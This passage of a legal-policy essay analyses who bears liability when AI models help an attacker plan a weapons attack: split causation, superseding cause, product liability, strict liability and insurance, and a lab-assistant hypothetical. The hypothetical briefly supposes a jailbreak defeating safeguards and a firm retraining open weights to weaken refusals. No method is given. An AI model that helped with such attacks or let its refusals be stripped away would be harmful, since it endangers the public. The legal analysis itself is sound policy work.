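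The four successive models create a gap in liability. Together they had the same effect as the single model, so it is 80% likely that a given attack would have failed if none of them had existed. But the newest added only 0.01 of the 0.05, so its developer can say it is 80% likely that the attack would have succeeded anyway. The developers of the other three can make a similar argument. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when it let women injured by a drug seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills. An attacker's chat records would usually identify the model used, but they wouldn't show whether another would have worked just as well.

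Chat records will often be the main evidence. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the attacker's conversations confidential.

### Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain

A company can also argue that the attacker's deliberate crime was a superseding cause, meaning that the crime, rather than the company's own carelessness, legally caused the harm. Fertiliser manufacturers won with this kind of argument after terrorists used explosives made from fertiliser to bomb the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Appeals courts threw out the lawsuits over both bombings. In the World Trade Center case, the court also stressed that the bombers had combined the fertiliser with other ingredients.

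The defence is weaker when the crime is what the precaution was meant to prevent. A company that leaves a bank vault open can hardly argue that the thief broke the chain of causation. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against airlines and airport security companies over the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly because passenger screening exists to stop hijackers. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68% responsible for the 1993 bombing and the terrorists 32%. The Port Authority had received warnings about a car bomb in its garage. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had immunity as a public body.

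AI developers look more like the airlines than the fertiliser companies. They publish thresholds for weapons risk, test for it and build classifiers to stop it, so they could not easily call such an attack unforeseeable. But a general danger is easier to foresee than a particular crime. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A similar defence would be stronger for a developer whose good monitoring found nothing than for one that chose not to monitor.

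Free speech may provide another defence. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a plaintiff argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A 1997 ruling that let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers gives her some support. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede the same.

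### Product liability

Victims can avoid the argument about carelessness by showing that the model was a defective product. In many states they would need to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. If the model had no classifier, the same model with one is a good candidate, since the latest classifiers add less than 1% to the cost of running a model.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, treating its app as a product where the claims concerned its design. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to classify AI systems as products nationwide. If other courts treat chatbots as products, the software firm could also face claims, because product liability can extend to every company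 that sells a defective product, though some states protect sellers that had no part in the defect.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so manufacturers gain much less by blaming the attacker. Victims still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused their injury, although courts can presume either in some technically complex cases. The directive does not apply to free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

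### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Some people want developers to pay for catastrophic misuse even if they were not careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous activities, as courts already treat blasting with explosives. A developer that expects to pay for every failure has a reason to look for safeguards regulators have not thought of, and victims would not have to reconstruct its internal decisions to prove carelessness.

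The strongest reason to doubt that full liability would work is that the harm could far exceed what a developer can pay. If a company worth $50 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, it could pay at most 5% of the damage before going bankrupt. It would therefore have only a small part of the incentive that liability is supposed to create. Weil proposes requiring insurance and letting courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened.

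Nuclear power provides a precedent for insuring AI companies. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund now provide about $16 billion, and the Act limits the operators' liability. An insurer for AI companies could charge more for an open-weight release or for a model without classifiers. But insurers have almost no past losses to base prices on, and one attack could bring claims against many of their customers at once. Ordinary commercial policies also often exclude CBRN attacks.

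Strict liability could discourage useful work, too. A developer earns only part of the value when its model helps someone invent a vaccine, but it would pay for all the harm when the model helps an attacker. Small companies and developers of open models might be unable to buy insurance at any price. Strict liability would also still require proof of causation, so it would not solve the problem of the four models.

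A modest insurance requirement for the largest developers still seems worthwhile. It would compensate victims of a smaller chemical or radiological attack and give insurers a financial reason to inspect developers' safeguards. It could not replace rules on prevention for attacks that no insurer could cover.

### The laboratory assistant case with different facts

In the opening case, a researcher at a customer's laboratory uses the software firm's assistant to plan an attack. The researcher is guilty on any version of the facts, and federal law punishes even an attempt to make a biological weapon with up to life in prison. But the researcher probably can't compensate many victims. The table shows which company would be responsible under each principle.

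| What went wrong | Control | Knowledge | Cheapest prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak defeated every safeguard, with no warning | Developer and cloud company | None of them | Unclear |
| The software firm ignored an alert about the researcher | Software firm, then cloud company | Software firm | Software firm |
| The cloud company switched off the developer's classifier | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
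| The software firm retrained an open model and weakened its refusals | Software firm; developer before release | Developer in general; software firm if it tested | Software firm |

If a new jailbreak defeated good safeguards, the victims would probably recover nothing in a negligence suit, since each company had taken reasonable care. Strict liability would make the biggest difference here, because it would hold the developer responsible anyway. The three state laws would require the developer to report the attack if it was large enough, but the developer would owe no penalty under them if it had followed its framework and reported on time.

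Suppose instead that the cloud company's classifier flagged the researcher several times, and the company passed the alerts to the software firm, which ignored them because the laboratory was its best customer. Suspending one user would have cost the firm almost nothing. The firm would struggle to call this a mere failure to warn, because it kept supplying the service to someone it had reason to suspect. A negligence claim against it would be fairly strong, although a five-person firm may have little money to pay damages. The state laws and the AI Act's rules on CBRN risk would hardly apply to it. Criminal charges are also unlikely, since federal law bans teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student intends one.

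All three principles would hold the cloud company responsible if it turned off the developer's classifier to speed up the service and told nobody. The developer would share the blame if it had never checked that the cloud company was running the classifier. Victims could sue the cloud company for negligence, and the developer could sue it for breach of contract. The state laws would not apply to the cloud company unless it was also a frontier developer. But if the developer had switched off a classifier it had promised in its own framework, an attorney general could seek a penalty even before anyone was hurt.

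Responsibility is least clear when someone alters open weights. The software firm chose to retrain the model, and it could have repeated the refusal tests and added a free classifier. The developer no longer had any control, but it knew when it published the weights that cheap retraining could remove the refusals. In an American court, the developer would argue that the firm had substantially changed the product, and the victims would reply that the change was foreseeable. Under the AI Act, the firm's retraining would almost certainly be too small to make it the provider of a new model. The provider's duties would stay with the original developer if its model was powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

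If the researcher had downloaded the model and altered it at home, no software firm or cloud company would be involved, so the victims could sue only the attacker and the developer. The developer could cite both the crime and the alteration in its defense. Under current law, the victims would probably get no compensation, even if the developer had released the weights without testing what an attacker could do with them.
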